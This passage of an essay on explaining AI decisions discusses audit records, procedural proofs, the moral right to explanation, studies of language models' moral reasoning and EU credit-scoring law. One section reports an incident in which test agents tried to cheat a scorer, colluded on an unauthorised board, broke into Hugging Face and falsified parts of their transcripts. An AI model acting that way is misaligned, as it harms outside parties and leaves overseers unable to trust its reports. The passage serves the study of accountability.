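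Suppose the lender refuses an applicant in May and a regulator asks about it in October. The lender has recorded the application it sent and the score it received. According to Piernot, company logs often leave out the model version, the prompt, the documents the system retrieved, the thresholds and any later processing of the result. If the supplier changed its prompt in June and the third company replaced its model in August, running the same application again in October may produce a different score. Without the missing details, nobody can say which configuration refused the applicant, and even a good explanation method applied in October would explain a different system from the one used in May.

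The companies could prevent most of this ignorance by keeping dated records of versions and settings, since it doesn't come from the complexity of neural networks. The regulator can also hold the lender to account for the whole chain, as Bovens's corporate strategy suggests, and leave it to recover the cost from its suppliers. That gives the lender a reason to demand proper records before it signs a contract, but a small lender may not have the bargaining power to get them from a large AI company.

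### What the records of the Hugging Face attack could establish

Even very detailed records may not fully explain why a system acted as it did. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days investigating on OpenAI's premises and reported what they learned in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged on an unauthorised message board, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' chains of thought.

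These records were good evidence of what had happened. Roughly 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 joined the attack. The investigators tried to trace each of 100 randomly sampled messages to the agent that wrote it. From this they estimated that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and they were looking for a way to cheat the automated scorer. Their reasoning records showed that they believed the scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had reached their answers. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had not set up any such check. An investigator with only a list of the agents' actions would have struggled to see why they put so much effort into defeating one.

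The records were weaker evidence of why each agent joined the attack. Investigators had an AI model label the motives that 100 agents expressed when they joined, and each agent could receive more than one label.

| Motive expressed in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to its task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
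| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

METR did not have time to check these labels in detail. Even if they are all correct, most agents expressed several motives, and the labels do not identify which one caused the behavior. Written reasoning may also omit what drove an agent, as the hint experiments showed for other models. Investigators could learn more by running the same model again with one circumstance changed, such as a task it could solve honestly. They could not do this with the model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it and said that its own researchers could not use it either.

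The investigators also had to trust much that they could not check. Some agents had falsified small parts of their own transcripts, though the cases METR found were obvious tests. There was so much text that the investigators left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. It often adopted the perspective of the agents it was reading about, and it made errors that the investigators missed for some time. They saw no sign that it had lied to them, but were not confident that they would have noticed.

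How OpenAI ran the test may matter more for holding it to account than the agents' motives. OpenAI's reasons for running the test as it did are separate from an agent's reason for attacking Hugging Face. For the evaluation, OpenAI had deliberately switched off its safeguards against hacking requests. It had used a benchmark whose creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the targets may be impossible to exploit as intended. It had also failed to keep the agents isolated from one another. A forum could question OpenAI's staff about all of this without understanding anything about the model's internal workings.

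But the inquiry did not cover several of the questions that bear most directly on the company's conduct, including how the agents' behaviour arose in training, whether the safeguards worked and how good OpenAI's own investigation of the incident was. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although METR says that nothing important to the conclusions was lost except where the text notes it. The investigators acknowledge that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

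Bovens allows for obligations that an actor takes on voluntarily, and bad publicity can count as a consequence, so the inquiry was a weak form of accountability. A legislature is a stronger forum. Painter (2026), in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September that policymakers need reliable information about what people have observed from AI systems. As Painter is METR's president, his evidence could help senators ask OpenAI better questions, but it could not replace OpenAI's answers.

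### Could procedure and liability replace explanation?

If forums can do so much without explanations, perhaps they could do without them altogether. Kroll and colleagues argue that disclosing a system's code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that its decisions are fair. They would have companies design systems that can prove procedural regularity, which means that every decision followed an announced set of rules, applied consistently. The proof can rely on cryptography. Before making any decisions, a lender publishes

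c = H(f, r)

where f is its model, r is a secret random number, and H is a function that turns them into a short code. The code reveals nothing useful about the model, but the lender cannot later find a different model that matches it. When the lender refuses an applicant with details x, it supplies a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical demonstration that the model sealed in c really does give the result y = f(x). The applicant can check the proof without seeing the model.

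In principle this works for a model of any complexity, although the proofs can take a lot of computing. The regulator could also use it in October to establish which model had refused the applicant in May. Kroll and colleagues say that similar techniques can show that a decision ignored a particular attribute, such as race. In a later article, *The fallacy of inscrutability*, Kroll (2018) goes further and rejects the idea that black-box systems make the logic of important decisions inscrutable.

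Proving that a procedure was applied consistently does not show that it was well justified, which Kroll and colleagues accept is a separate challenge. The Dutch tax authority could have proved that it applied the same risk model to every parent, and the model would still have used nationality. In *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, Kim (2017) replies to Kroll and colleagues that technical tools alone cannot prevent discriminatory outcomes, because the causes of bias often lie in wider social processes rather than in the code. For example, a lender's model can ignore race and still reproduce its effects through postcodes. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Transparency's AI Problem* argues on democratic grounds that affected communities should have a say in policy, especially in criminal justice, and that technical assurances cannot replace this.

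Liability for outcomes, which Kroll and colleagues do not propose, would partly fill this gap. If a company must pay for the harm its system does, whatever the cause, it has a reason to prevent harm even when nobody can explain the system. This could work well for Hugging Face, which knows that somebody broke into its systems, or for a customer whose bank froze her account by mistake. It would work badly for an applicant whom a lender wrongly refused, because nobody can observe whether she would have repaid. She would have to find another way to show that the refusal was wrong, and to do that she may need to know its cause.

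A company can pay compensation without explaining or justifying anything. That would not be accountability by Bovens's definition, and a rich company might come to treat the payments as an ordinary cost. It seems better to combine liability with a duty on the company's people to justify their decision to use the system, backed by records of what they tested and what they knew. Neither the liability nor the duty requires a faithful account of the model's internal workings.

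An explanation of why a system acted as it did is much harder to do without when a forum wants to prevent a repeat. One of Bovens's three standards for assessing accountability is whether it helps institutions learn. OpenAI could compensate Hugging Face in full and dismiss whoever approved the test without knowing what in the training had made hundreds of agents willing to join an attack that many of them recognised as outside their task. Unless somebody finds that out, the next model may have the same tendency.

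## Does opacity undermine ethical reasoning?

In 2009 Washington, D.C. introduced IMPACT, a system that evaluated the city's teachers with a complex, proprietary statistical model. The city used the results to help decide whom to dismiss. Teachers who lost their jobs could find nobody to tell them why. Sarah Bax, a maths teacher, asked how the city could justify judging people by a measure it could not explain.

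Her question links two separate issues. The city might have had an excellent justification for using the model without knowing how it scored a particular teacher, or it might have known exactly how the model scored her without having a good reason to dismiss anyone on that basis.

### The argument for a right to explanation

Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, discusses Bax's case and argues that people have a moral right to explanations. A right, on her account, limits what decision-makers may do. People have one if the limit protects a weighty and widespread interest from a real threat, protects it better than the alternatives would, and costs no more than everyone could reasonably accept. She therefore has to defend these claims:

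1. People have a weighty interest in informed self-advocacy.
2. Opaque decisions threaten that interest.
3. Explanations protect it better than the alternatives.
4. Institutions can provide those explanations at a tolerable cost.

Informed self-advocacy is the ability to represent one's interests and values to decision-makers and to pursue them within an institution. A loan applicant exercises it if she objects to a proposed rule on the use of postcodes, clears a debt to qualify, or gets a mistaken refusal corrected. Josef K., in Kafka's *The Trial*, can do none of this because he never learns the charge on which the authorities arrest him and eventually have him killed.

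The argument applies only to hierarchical institutions that people cannot reasonably avoid, such as courts and firms that control access to important goods. A bank probably qualifies if people need credit to carry out their plans, but a service that recommends films does not.

Few people would deny that this interest matters or that secrecy about the rules threatens it, since nobody can plan around a rule she doesn't know. But a bureaucracy can keep people just as ignorant without a computer, as Josef K.'s case shows, and Vredenburgh intends her argument to apply to human bureaucracies as well as computer systems.

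She asks for less than the phrase "right to explanation" suggests. A normative explanation gives the relevant rule and the main reasons for it, or for applying it in this case. A causal explanation describes what generally brings about the result that the rule rewards, such as what makes borrowers more likely to repay a loan. Neither kind describes how the model calculated one applicant's score, so the right does not require the counterfactuals that Wachter and colleagues proposed.

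### Would something else protect people better?

Kyle Behm, the job applicant with bipolar disorder mentioned earlier, never got an explanation, but a friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. His father, a retired lawyer, used that information to file a discrimination complaint. People might seem to need only this kind of evidence to contest a decision, and it costs a company less to provide than an explanation.

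Vredenburgh replies that most people in Behm's position do not have a lawyer for a father and would not recognise the evidence for what it was. She gives the example of employers who check applicants' credit scores. An applicant who learns that she was rejected because of her score knows the cause of the decision. But she may not know that the employer treats the score as a sign of trustworthiness, or that it is a doubtful sign of it. Until she knows the employer's reason, she cannot challenge it.

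This is a good argument for making employers state and defend their rules, but a much weaker one for requiring anyone to explain a model's output. An employer can say why it uses credit scores even if nobody there can follow the scoring formula.

Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue in *No right to an explanation* that in most cases people have no such right. They consider a right to an explanation of a specific bureaucratic decision, a right based on public reason (roughly, that those who hold power owe citizens a justification they could all accept), and a right to a higher-level explanation of a whole automated system. In their view, each is superfluous, impossible to satisfy or not the best way to get what its supporters want. The case of the mortgage applicant Aisha supports the claim that an explanation can be superfluous, because she could find the false debt figure in her file without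 learning how the bank's model used it.

They concede that sometimes only an explanation would reveal an unjustified decision, but consider such cases too rare and scattered to justify something as weighty as a right. Rarity alone seems a poor reason. Few people ever need a defence lawyer, but the right to one matters because nobody knows in advance who will. If one refusal in 200 were wrong in a way that only an explanation could expose, a lender that refuses 20,000 people a year would leave 100 of them without a remedy.

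Whether those 100 people justify explaining 20,000 refusals depends on what the explanations cost and whether they would expose the mistakes. Current methods often would not. The applicant whose Shapley values gave zero weight to a wrongly recorded debt would have left satisfied, without discovering the error. So the objection is strong against a right to have individual outputs explained, but much weaker against a duty to state the rule and give reasons for it.

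London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, argues that when knowledge of causes is patchy, it can matter more that a method demonstrably works than that somebody can explain it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone understood how it worked, and they still prescribe lithium as a mood stabiliser without fully understanding why it helps. Suppose a readable program misses 15 of every 100 tumours and an opaque one misses five. A patient who insists on the readable program triples her risk of a missed tumour to get an explanation she may have no use for.

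London seems right about that patient. But she and her doctor want the same thing, and later tests will usually show whether the program was correct. A refused borrower's interests conflict with the lender's, and nobody finds out whether she would have repaid. A lending model's reliability is therefore much harder to prove in the cases that matter most to the people it refuses.

The models that contained the asthma rule predicted deaths well on the hospitals' own records, so accuracy on such records is not enough to show that a system is reliable. London allows for this by asking regulators to limit each system to the specific tasks for which it has been validated. Reliability also depends on the goal. A system that reliably picks the treatment with the longest survival may choose badly for a patient who would give up a few months to avoid the side effects. She needs to know what the system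 was designed to optimize, and its developers can tell her that without explaining its calculations.

Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, argues that the kind of explanation we have moral reasons to want is difficult, perhaps impossible, to extract from automated systems. She would judge these systems by their outcomes instead. If people want a decision-maker's reasons, it is hard to see how a table of numerical weights could have any. But the bank has reasons for using the model, and Vredenburgh wants it to give those.

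### Do people ask more of machines than of each other?

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, suspect that AI is held to a higher standard of transparency than people are. They review evidence that human decisions are often opaque, sometimes even to the person who makes them. A judge explains a sentence by citing the offence and the defendant's record, and nobody expects her to describe what happened in her brain. Zerilli and colleagues think explanations of AI decisions should be given at the same level. They worry that some proposals for regulating AI demand an account of a system's inner workings that no human decision-maker could match.

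Karlan and Kugelberg similarly object that supporters of a right to an explanation demand more justification for automated decisions than for other decisions in similar areas of policy. For instance, a health agency might close schools based on an epidemic model that hardly any parent could follow.

Vredenburgh applies the same standard to bureaucracies and algorithms, so these objections do little to weaken her argument. They are stronger objections to banning a model for its opacity when the loan officer it replaces is equally opaque.

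Loan officers and models still differ in ways that could justify different demands. An officer's stated reason may be untrue, but he can be held to it in later cases. If he says he refused one applicant because of her debts and then approves someone with the same income and larger debts, his manager can ask him to explain the difference. A SHAP value for one applicant doesn't commit the lender to treating the next one in any particular way. One model may also decide every application a bank receives, so a single bad rule can affect far more people than one officer's prejudice.

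Models are also easier to examine than people in one respect, which supports Zerilli and colleagues. A lender can run its model a thousand times with one fact changed, but it cannot have an officer forget the first decision and decide the same case again. Someone who prefers human decisions because they are transparent may therefore be wrong about which is more transparent.

Vredenburgh also has to show that institutions can afford to honor the right. Detailed explanations tailored to each person would cost them too much, while simple ones might be useless to the people who receive them. She proposes requiring only a high-level description of the rules, with free experts to help people use it. She points out that British guidance already tells employers to set clear rules for discipline and record their reasons. For a complex model, she suggests that the institution keep using the model to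 make decisions and explain them with a simpler approximation.

This looks like the weakest part of her case. She says herself that false explanations are useless or harmful. Suppose the simple version agrees with the model on 95 of every 100 applicants. For the other five, the lender would cite a rule that did not produce the decision. Those five are likely to be unusual, and a model trained on ordinary applicants is perhaps most likely to be wrong about them. The lender could fix this by treating the published rule as binding, so that anyone who satisfies it gets the loan regardless of the model's output. But it would then lose some of the accuracy that led it to choose the complex model.

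### Knowing the cause and judging fairness

Under the earlier linear loan formula, two women with identical files each lose 120 points for two missed payments and score 450, so the lender refuses them both. One missed the payments because she had spent the money on a holiday, and the other because she was in hospital, too ill to open her post.

Everyone involved can know precisely what caused these refusals. The lender may have sound evidence that people who miss payments default more often whatever the reason they missed them, so the score is accurate for both women. One person might still think it unfair to refuse the second woman over payments she missed because she was ill. Another might answer that a lender is not a charity and may price the risk it finds. They could agree on every fact about the model and the borrowers and still disagree about who should bear the consequences of bad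 luck.

The causes of a decision can still matter to its fairness. Imagine two lenders that each receive 100 applications from the north of a city and 100 from the south. For each lender, 30 of the northern applicants and ten of the southern applicants have high debts. One lender refuses everyone with high debts. The other ignores debt and refuses 30 northerners and ten southerners chosen at random, because its owner dislikes the north. Both lenders refuse the same share of each group. The first policy may be open to criticism, but the second is plainly indefensible, and a northerner cannot tell from a refusal letter which policy was applied to her.

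This is a problem for Taylor's recommendation to judge systems by their outcomes. An auditor who looks only at refusal rates in each district would rate the lenders the same. She could tell them apart by comparing refusals among people with similar debts, but to choose that comparison she must already suspect that debt is the legitimate cause and district the illegitimate one. She can use outcomes here instead of an explanation of the model, but she is still using them to find out what causes the refusals.

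She may not need an explanation method either. If the lenders use models, she can change the district on an application, run it again several times and see whether the chance of refusal changes.

In other cases the cause nearly settles the matter. Vredenburgh describes an algorithm that the Australian government used to find people who had been overpaid welfare benefits. It spread a person's annual income evenly over every fortnight. Suppose someone earned 2,600 dollars in each of ten fortnights and nothing in the other sixteen. Her income for the year was 26,000 dollars, so the algorithm would treat her as having earned 1,000 dollars in every fortnight, including the sixteen in which she had no work and properly claimed benefits. It could then send her a demand for money she did not owe.

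Anyone who learns the averaging rule can see what is wrong with it without reconstructing an individual case. Vredenburgh uses the example to show that a general description of a rule is often enough to hold an institution to account. The unfairness is easy to see here partly because the rule is a single division, and partly because the algorithm got the woman's income wrong, whereas the lender was right about the payments missed while in hospital.

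### The moral reasons that language models give

Unlike a scoring model, a language model can state a rule and offer reasons to justify it, but hint experiments have shown that a model's written reasoning can leave out what produced its answer. Several studies from 2026 examine moral reasons in particular.

Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, put six familiar dilemmas to 13 language models. In one, the Heinz dilemma, a man must decide whether to steal a drug that could save his wife. The researchers used three kinds of prompt, which asked the models to answer directly, to reason step by step, or to answer as a moral philosopher, and collected more than 600 responses. They then used another language model to assign each response to one of psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development. People at the lowest stages reason from punishment and self-interest,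 those in the middle from social expectations and rules, and those at the top from abstract principles.

About 86% of the responses fell into the top two stages, compared with roughly 20% for people. Only 10% were at stage 4, where about half of human adults are. Each model's average was between 5.00 and 6.00, and changing how the models were asked made no statistically significant difference. Kasat and colleagues call this "moral ventriloquism", meaning that training has taught models to talk like mature moral reasoners without the development that such talk normally reflects.

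The stage figures alone are weak evidence that the models are not reasoning. A moral philosopher would probably also score near the top on every dilemma, and nobody would conclude that she was not reasoning. The highest stages closely resemble the answers developers train models to give, and Kasat and colleagues acknowledge that this could make their interpretation circular.

They put more weight on what they call moral decoupling, where a model defends its choice in high-stage language but chooses an action more typical of stage 3 or 4. This was most pronounced in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B. But reasoning and choices were strongly associated across all the models. It is also unclear how an action can belong to a stage. Kohlberg classified people by the reasons they gave, and a person at any stage may decide that Heinz should or should not steal the drug.

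*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) compares models' reasons directly with people's. Three people and seven models judged each of 500 short cases from ETHICS, a well-known set of moral questions, and explained their judgments. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority human verdict in 88% to 89% of cases. Any two people agreed with each other about as often, in 88% of cases.

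Agreement on reasons was much lower. Some questions let people and models choose several moral principles from a list of ten, such as harm, truthfulness and promise-keeping. For these, the overlap between two answers is the number of principles that appear in both, divided by the number that appear in at least one. If one person picks harm and respect and another picks harm and promise-keeping, the overlap is one third. Other questions allowed only one reason, and agreement is how often two answers matched.

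| Reasons compared | Between people | Between the three leading models | Between people and all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday wrongdoing, principles chosen | 0.420 | 0.687 | 0.350 |
| Duties and excuses, principles chosen | 0.265 | 0.478 | 0.235 |
| Duties and excuses, what is wrong with the excuse | 0.632 | 0.767 | 0.537 |
| Justice, why someone does or doesn't deserve something | 0.727 | 0.760 | 0.648 |

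The low figures in the last column are less alarming when compared with those in the first, because people who agree that something is wrong also often disagree about why. On duties and excuses, for example, a person shares few principles with a model (0.235), but only slightly more with another person (0.265).

The better evidence is that the models all differ from people in the same way. In one case, a man asked whether he is supposed to pay cash at a toll booth says no, because he stole the car. People and models all rejected the excuse, but two of the three people called it irrelevant to the toll, while every model called it morally wrong. The models' answers seem to reflect the theft more than the question. Across all the cases about excuses, people most often answered that the excuse was irrelevant (37.9%), while the three leading models chose "morally wrong" 57.0% of the time. They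 also mentioned promise-keeping much less than people did.

Machidon and colleagues drew their annotators from a pool of five people, all with a broadly Central European background, so another group might well give a different human baseline. They also treat the reasons as what a model expresses and do not claim that those reasons caused its verdict.

### Looking for moral frameworks inside the model

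In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) asked models to reason about moral questions in four steps. At each step, another model divided 100 points among five ethical theories, including one based on an act's consequences and another based on moral duty. In about 3,600 responses from GPT-5, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, the theory with the most points changed in 55% to 58% of the moves from one step to the next. Only 16% to 18% of responses kept the same leading theory throughout.

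A change in the leading theory from one step to the next may be a slight shift of emphasis, because the leading theory at a step typically got only about 35 of the 100 points. A good moral argument might also move from consequences to duties. In a separate experiment with six models, those that reasoned in steps and could draw on any theory matched the benchmark answers 60.8% of the time. Confining them to one theory reduced this to 53.4%.

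The researchers then trained linear probes, the simple detectors described earlier, to predict the mixture of theories in a step from the internal activity of Llama and Qwen. The probes predicted it 17% to 22% better than a baseline given only the step's number. This suggests that the moral vocabulary has some counterpart inside the network, but it does not show that the counterpart produces the verdict. When the researchers altered the activity to test its influence, the link between keeping to one theory and answering correctly got stronger in Qwen and disappeared in Llama. However, they compressed the altered models but not the originals, so compression may have contributed to these changes.

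Three trained annotators gave almost the same average coherence scores to responses that kept to one theory, switched a little or switched a lot (81.2, 81.3 and 81.2 out of 100). Either switching does not make an argument less coherent, or a single overall score is too crude to detect the effect. Huang and colleagues say they cannot tell from their data which explanation is right.

### More favourable evidence

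MoReBench (Chiu et al., 2025) assesses the quality of a model's moral analysis, not just its verdict. It contains 1,000 dilemmas, and 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for what a good analysis should include. A criterion might require the response to identify everyone a decision affects. An automated judge checks each response against the criteria, some of which count for more than others. Chiu and colleagues found that larger models were not reliably better and that models favoured particular ethical theories.

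Leading models score only around 60% to 75% on this test. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that these scores understate what the models can do. The experts had to list what matters in a dilemma, whereas the models had to write an essay about it, and a good essay leaves out some of what matters. When Zhu and Lazar gave models the experts' task on 100 of the dilemmas, lists by Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 covered 84% to 89% of what the experts had listed, compared with 68% to 72% for the same models' essays.

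Zhu and Lazar also found fault with the experts' criteria. When an expert and a model made roughly the same moral point, responses met the model's version 89.4% of the time and the expert's version 81.4%. The experts tended to add conditions or ask for two things at once, despite instructions to keep to one. When they had models rewrite the 44% of criteria that broke MoReBench's own generality requirement, the average score rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

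This is a fair criticism of the benchmark, and it removes much of the evidence that models overlook what matters in a dilemma. It less clearly shows that they are skilled at moral reasoning. A Llama model with only three billion parameters covered 81% of the experts' points, which suggests that listing considerations is easy. After the rewriting, the small Gemma 3 4B scored 89.0 and the far larger Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 88.9, so the improved test barely distinguishes them.

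Zhu and Lazar also report that for every consideration only the experts listed, the models listed 2.26 that the experts did not. Most of this difference comes from points about how to frame the problem, connect reasons to a conclusion or admit uncertainty. When only consequences, duties and rights, and the obligations of particular roles are counted, the gap narrows to 1,448 for the models and 1,330 for the experts.

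Zhu and Lazar acknowledge limits to their conclusion. No people have written the essays for comparison, so a score of 70 could be better or worse than a human one. The benchmark does not test whether a recommendation follows from the considerations before it. They also say their results leave open whether models reach their judgements for the right sort of reasons.

### Can a right verdict be trusted in a new case?

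Suppose the driver at the toll booth had said that he need not pay because he had borrowed the car from his sister, rather than because he had stolen it. Anyone who rejected the first excuse because ownership has nothing to do with the toll should reject this one too. Someone who rejected the first because stealing is wrong no longer has that objection. The two reasons supported the same verdict in the first case, but a small change in the facts could lead them to different verdicts.

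If a model relies on the reason it states, a person can at least foresee this. She can read "morally wrong", notice that the new driver has done nothing wrong, and check the verdict with particular care. If the stated reason is unfaithful, she loses that warning. She then has only the model's record on earlier cases, and must hope that the new case resembles them in the features the model uses.

London's argument is less reassuring in ethics than in medicine, because no later test can show that a moral verdict was right in the way a biopsy can show that a program was right about a tumour. Researchers mostly measure reliability by agreement with people, so they learn little about how reliable a program is in cases that nobody has yet judged.

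Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, show that models can agree with people about whether someone is responsible for their behaviour but disagree about whether it should affect their treatment. They described two patients who need the same kidney, one of whom had drunk heavily, taken drugs, smoked or eaten badly. People in an earlier study had rated that patient's responsibility for the behaviour at an average of 4.42 on a five-point scale, and 19 configurations of 12 models averaged 4.43. Most people then gave the kidney to the other patient. The models mostly chose to decide at random, and their stated reason was that letting the behaviour count would be unfair. Switching on extended reasoning brought most models' judgements of responsibility closer to people's but, if anything, moved their choices further away.

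The models' position is coherent. Many people would say that a smoker is responsible for smoking and still deserves an equal chance of treatment. But a hospital that tested the models only on responsibility, and found almost perfect agreement, would not have known that they would allocate kidneys differently from most people.

A model's answers can also contradict each other. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) told three models to reason within a single ethical theory, gave them three versions of each scenario, and translated their answers into formal logic to look for contradictions between them. The share of contradictory pairs ranged from almost none to 78%, depending on the theory and the scenario. The models were small, with 7 to 20 billion parameters, and each scenario provided only three pairs to compare, so the top figure is weak evidence about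 today's leading models.

A persuasive user can change a model's verdict too. Huang and colleagues challenged 40 of the earlier responses with three kinds of pressure, including an appeal to authority. Models changed or modified their judgement in 88.3% of the challenges to responses that had switched between theories, and in 68.3% of the challenges to those that had not. The difference may be less certain than these figures suggest, because each response counted three times. Even the lower figure is worrying, because an argument that keeps to one theory looks principled, yet models usually changed or modified the judgements they had defended this way.

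A person can still learn from a model's moral reasoning. If a model's output mentions that a patient once made a promise to her family, a hospital ethics committee can ask the patient about the promise and decide how much it should count, just as students could check the AI's arguments about LSAT questions.

However, if the committee lets the model decide the next case unsupervised, it matters a great deal whether the promise influenced the model's verdict. The committee could first remove the promise and run the case again, as the loan officer could with her colleague's note. Kasat and colleagues suggest a harder test, using pairs of dilemmas in which the most high-minded answer differs from the correct action. A model that had learned only the language of moral principle should tend to choose the high-minded answer over the correct one.

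## What does the law require to be explained?

Someone refused a loan in the European Union may be able to demand an explanation under several laws. In the United States, a lender that refuses an applicant must give specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. These laws differ on who must give the explanation and what it must contain, and none specifies an explanation method.

### Did the GDPR contain a right to explanation?

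The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. Article 22 prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. A company relying on a contract or consent must at least let the person have a human intervene, state her view and contest the decision. Under Article 15(1)(h), she can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the significance and likely consequences of the processing.

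The word "explanation" appears in the GDPR only in recital 71, which is part of the preamble. The recital includes a right to obtain an explanation of the decision among the safeguards people should have. Recitals help courts interpret a law but are not binding by themselves. *European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision-Making and a "Right to Explanation"* (Goodman and Flaxman, 2017) nevertheless concluded that the GDPR created such a right.

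Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi disagreed, arguing in a 2016 article that the right does not exist. They pointed out that legislators had removed it from the binding text. They also relied on Articles 13 and 14, which use the same phrase as Article 15, "the logic involved", to describe what a company must tell people when it obtains their data. The company has not made a decision at that stage, so it can only describe how its system works in general. If the phrase means the same in Article 15, a refused applicant is entitled only to that general description.

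Selbst and Powles (2017) replied in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* that the information has to be meaningful to the person who asks for it. A leaflet about credit scoring does not give an applicant enough information to contest a refusal. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose interpretation of EU law binds national courts, has since settled much of this dispute in two credit cases.

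### SCHUFA and the missing decision-maker

SCHUFA is a German company that scores people's creditworthiness for lenders. One lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after SCHUFA had supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and described its methods in broad terms, but it refused to reveal which factors it had used or how it had weighted them, because it regarded these as trade secrets. It also said that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the decisions. The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint, and she went to court in Wiesbaden.

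In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks refuse a loan in almost all cases where the score is too low. If only the lender's refusal had counted as a decision, nobody could have given OQ, the loan applicant, the information about her score, because SCHUFA, which calculated it, would not have owed her the information and the lender would not have had it. The ruling puts the duty to explain on the company that holds the evidence, which helps with the problem Piernot described, where organisations must explain decisions but lack the records to do so.

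It also means that this kind of scoring is unlawful unless an exception applies. According to MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling*, the CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to determine whether the score had been decisive in OQ's case, whether an exception applied, and whether SCHUFA had met the GDPR's other requirements. The Wiesbaden judges had already expressed serious doubts about the German provision meant to authorise such scoring.

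It is unclear how much a human has to contribute before the score no longer counts as the decision. If a bank's loan officers overrule one low score in four, someone could argue either way about whether the bank draws strongly on the score. It is also unclear whether the same reasoning covers a bank that builds its own model. The CJEU wanted partly to prevent cases where one company produces the score, another acts on it, and neither has to explain it, which cannot happen when the bank does its own scoring.

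### The ten-euro phone contract

In the second case, an Austrian mobile operator refused to give a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month, relying on an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The refusal was strange because, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), CK's credit score was good.

An Austrian court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by failing to give a woman meaningful information about the logic involved in an automated decision about her, or at least an adequate reason for withholding it. The ruling was final, but a different court had to enforce it and did not know what the company had to disclose. That court asked the CJEU, which answered on 27 February 2025.

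According to the CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Sending her the algorithm is not enough, because an algorithm is not a concise and intelligible explanation. The law firm Arthur Cox (2025) notes that a detailed description of every step would fail for the same reason. She needs the information to give her view of the decision and contest it, as Article 22 allows, and a file of numerical weights would not help her do either. She may also be entitled to see the credit profile the company generated about her.

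The CJEU suggested that it could be appropriate to tell people how far different data would have led to a different result. This is in effect a counterfactual explanation, which Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell had proposed in 2017. Under the two-input loan rule, a lender could write: "We used our records of your income and your debt. Your debt is recorded as high. If it had been low, we would have approved your loan."

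The CJEU presented this as one suitable way to explain a decision, so companies don't have to use it in every case. The words "actually applied" are stricter and seem to exclude an account of a simpler model that the company never used, although whether explanation methods can provide anything better is a separate question.

Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that its algorithm was a trade secret. The CJEU ruled that a company that claims this must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. National law cannot automatically exclude access whenever a trade secret is at stake. Austria had such a rule in section 4(6) of its data protection act, and datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* reports that the rule is contrary to EU law. A scoring company can therefore no longer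 withhold information simply by claiming a trade secret, as SCHUFA did with OQ.

The GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of an individual decision, as Selbst and Powles argued. This right applies only to solely automated decisions. If an officer seriously considers an application and treats an automated score as one factor among several, Article 15(1)(h) probably doesn't entitle the applicant to an explanation of the logic behind the score.

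### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system, from the deployer, which uses it. If a software company sells a credit model to a bank, the software company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. The Act's strictest rules apply to high-risk systems. Annex III lists uses that can make a system high-risk, including employment, education and credit assessment.

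Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The provider must give the deployer, such as a bank, instructions that cover the system's accuracy and limitations and, where applicable, information that helps to explain its output. Article 13 does not require the provider to give any of this information to the bank's applicants.

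Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that the people who oversee it can understand its limits, stay aware of the temptation to rely on it too much, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output. The article therefore mainly concerns the loan officer.

Article 86 gives an affected person the right to ask the deployer for an explanation. The right applies when the deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and of the main elements of the decision. The article excludes systems for managing critical infrastructure.

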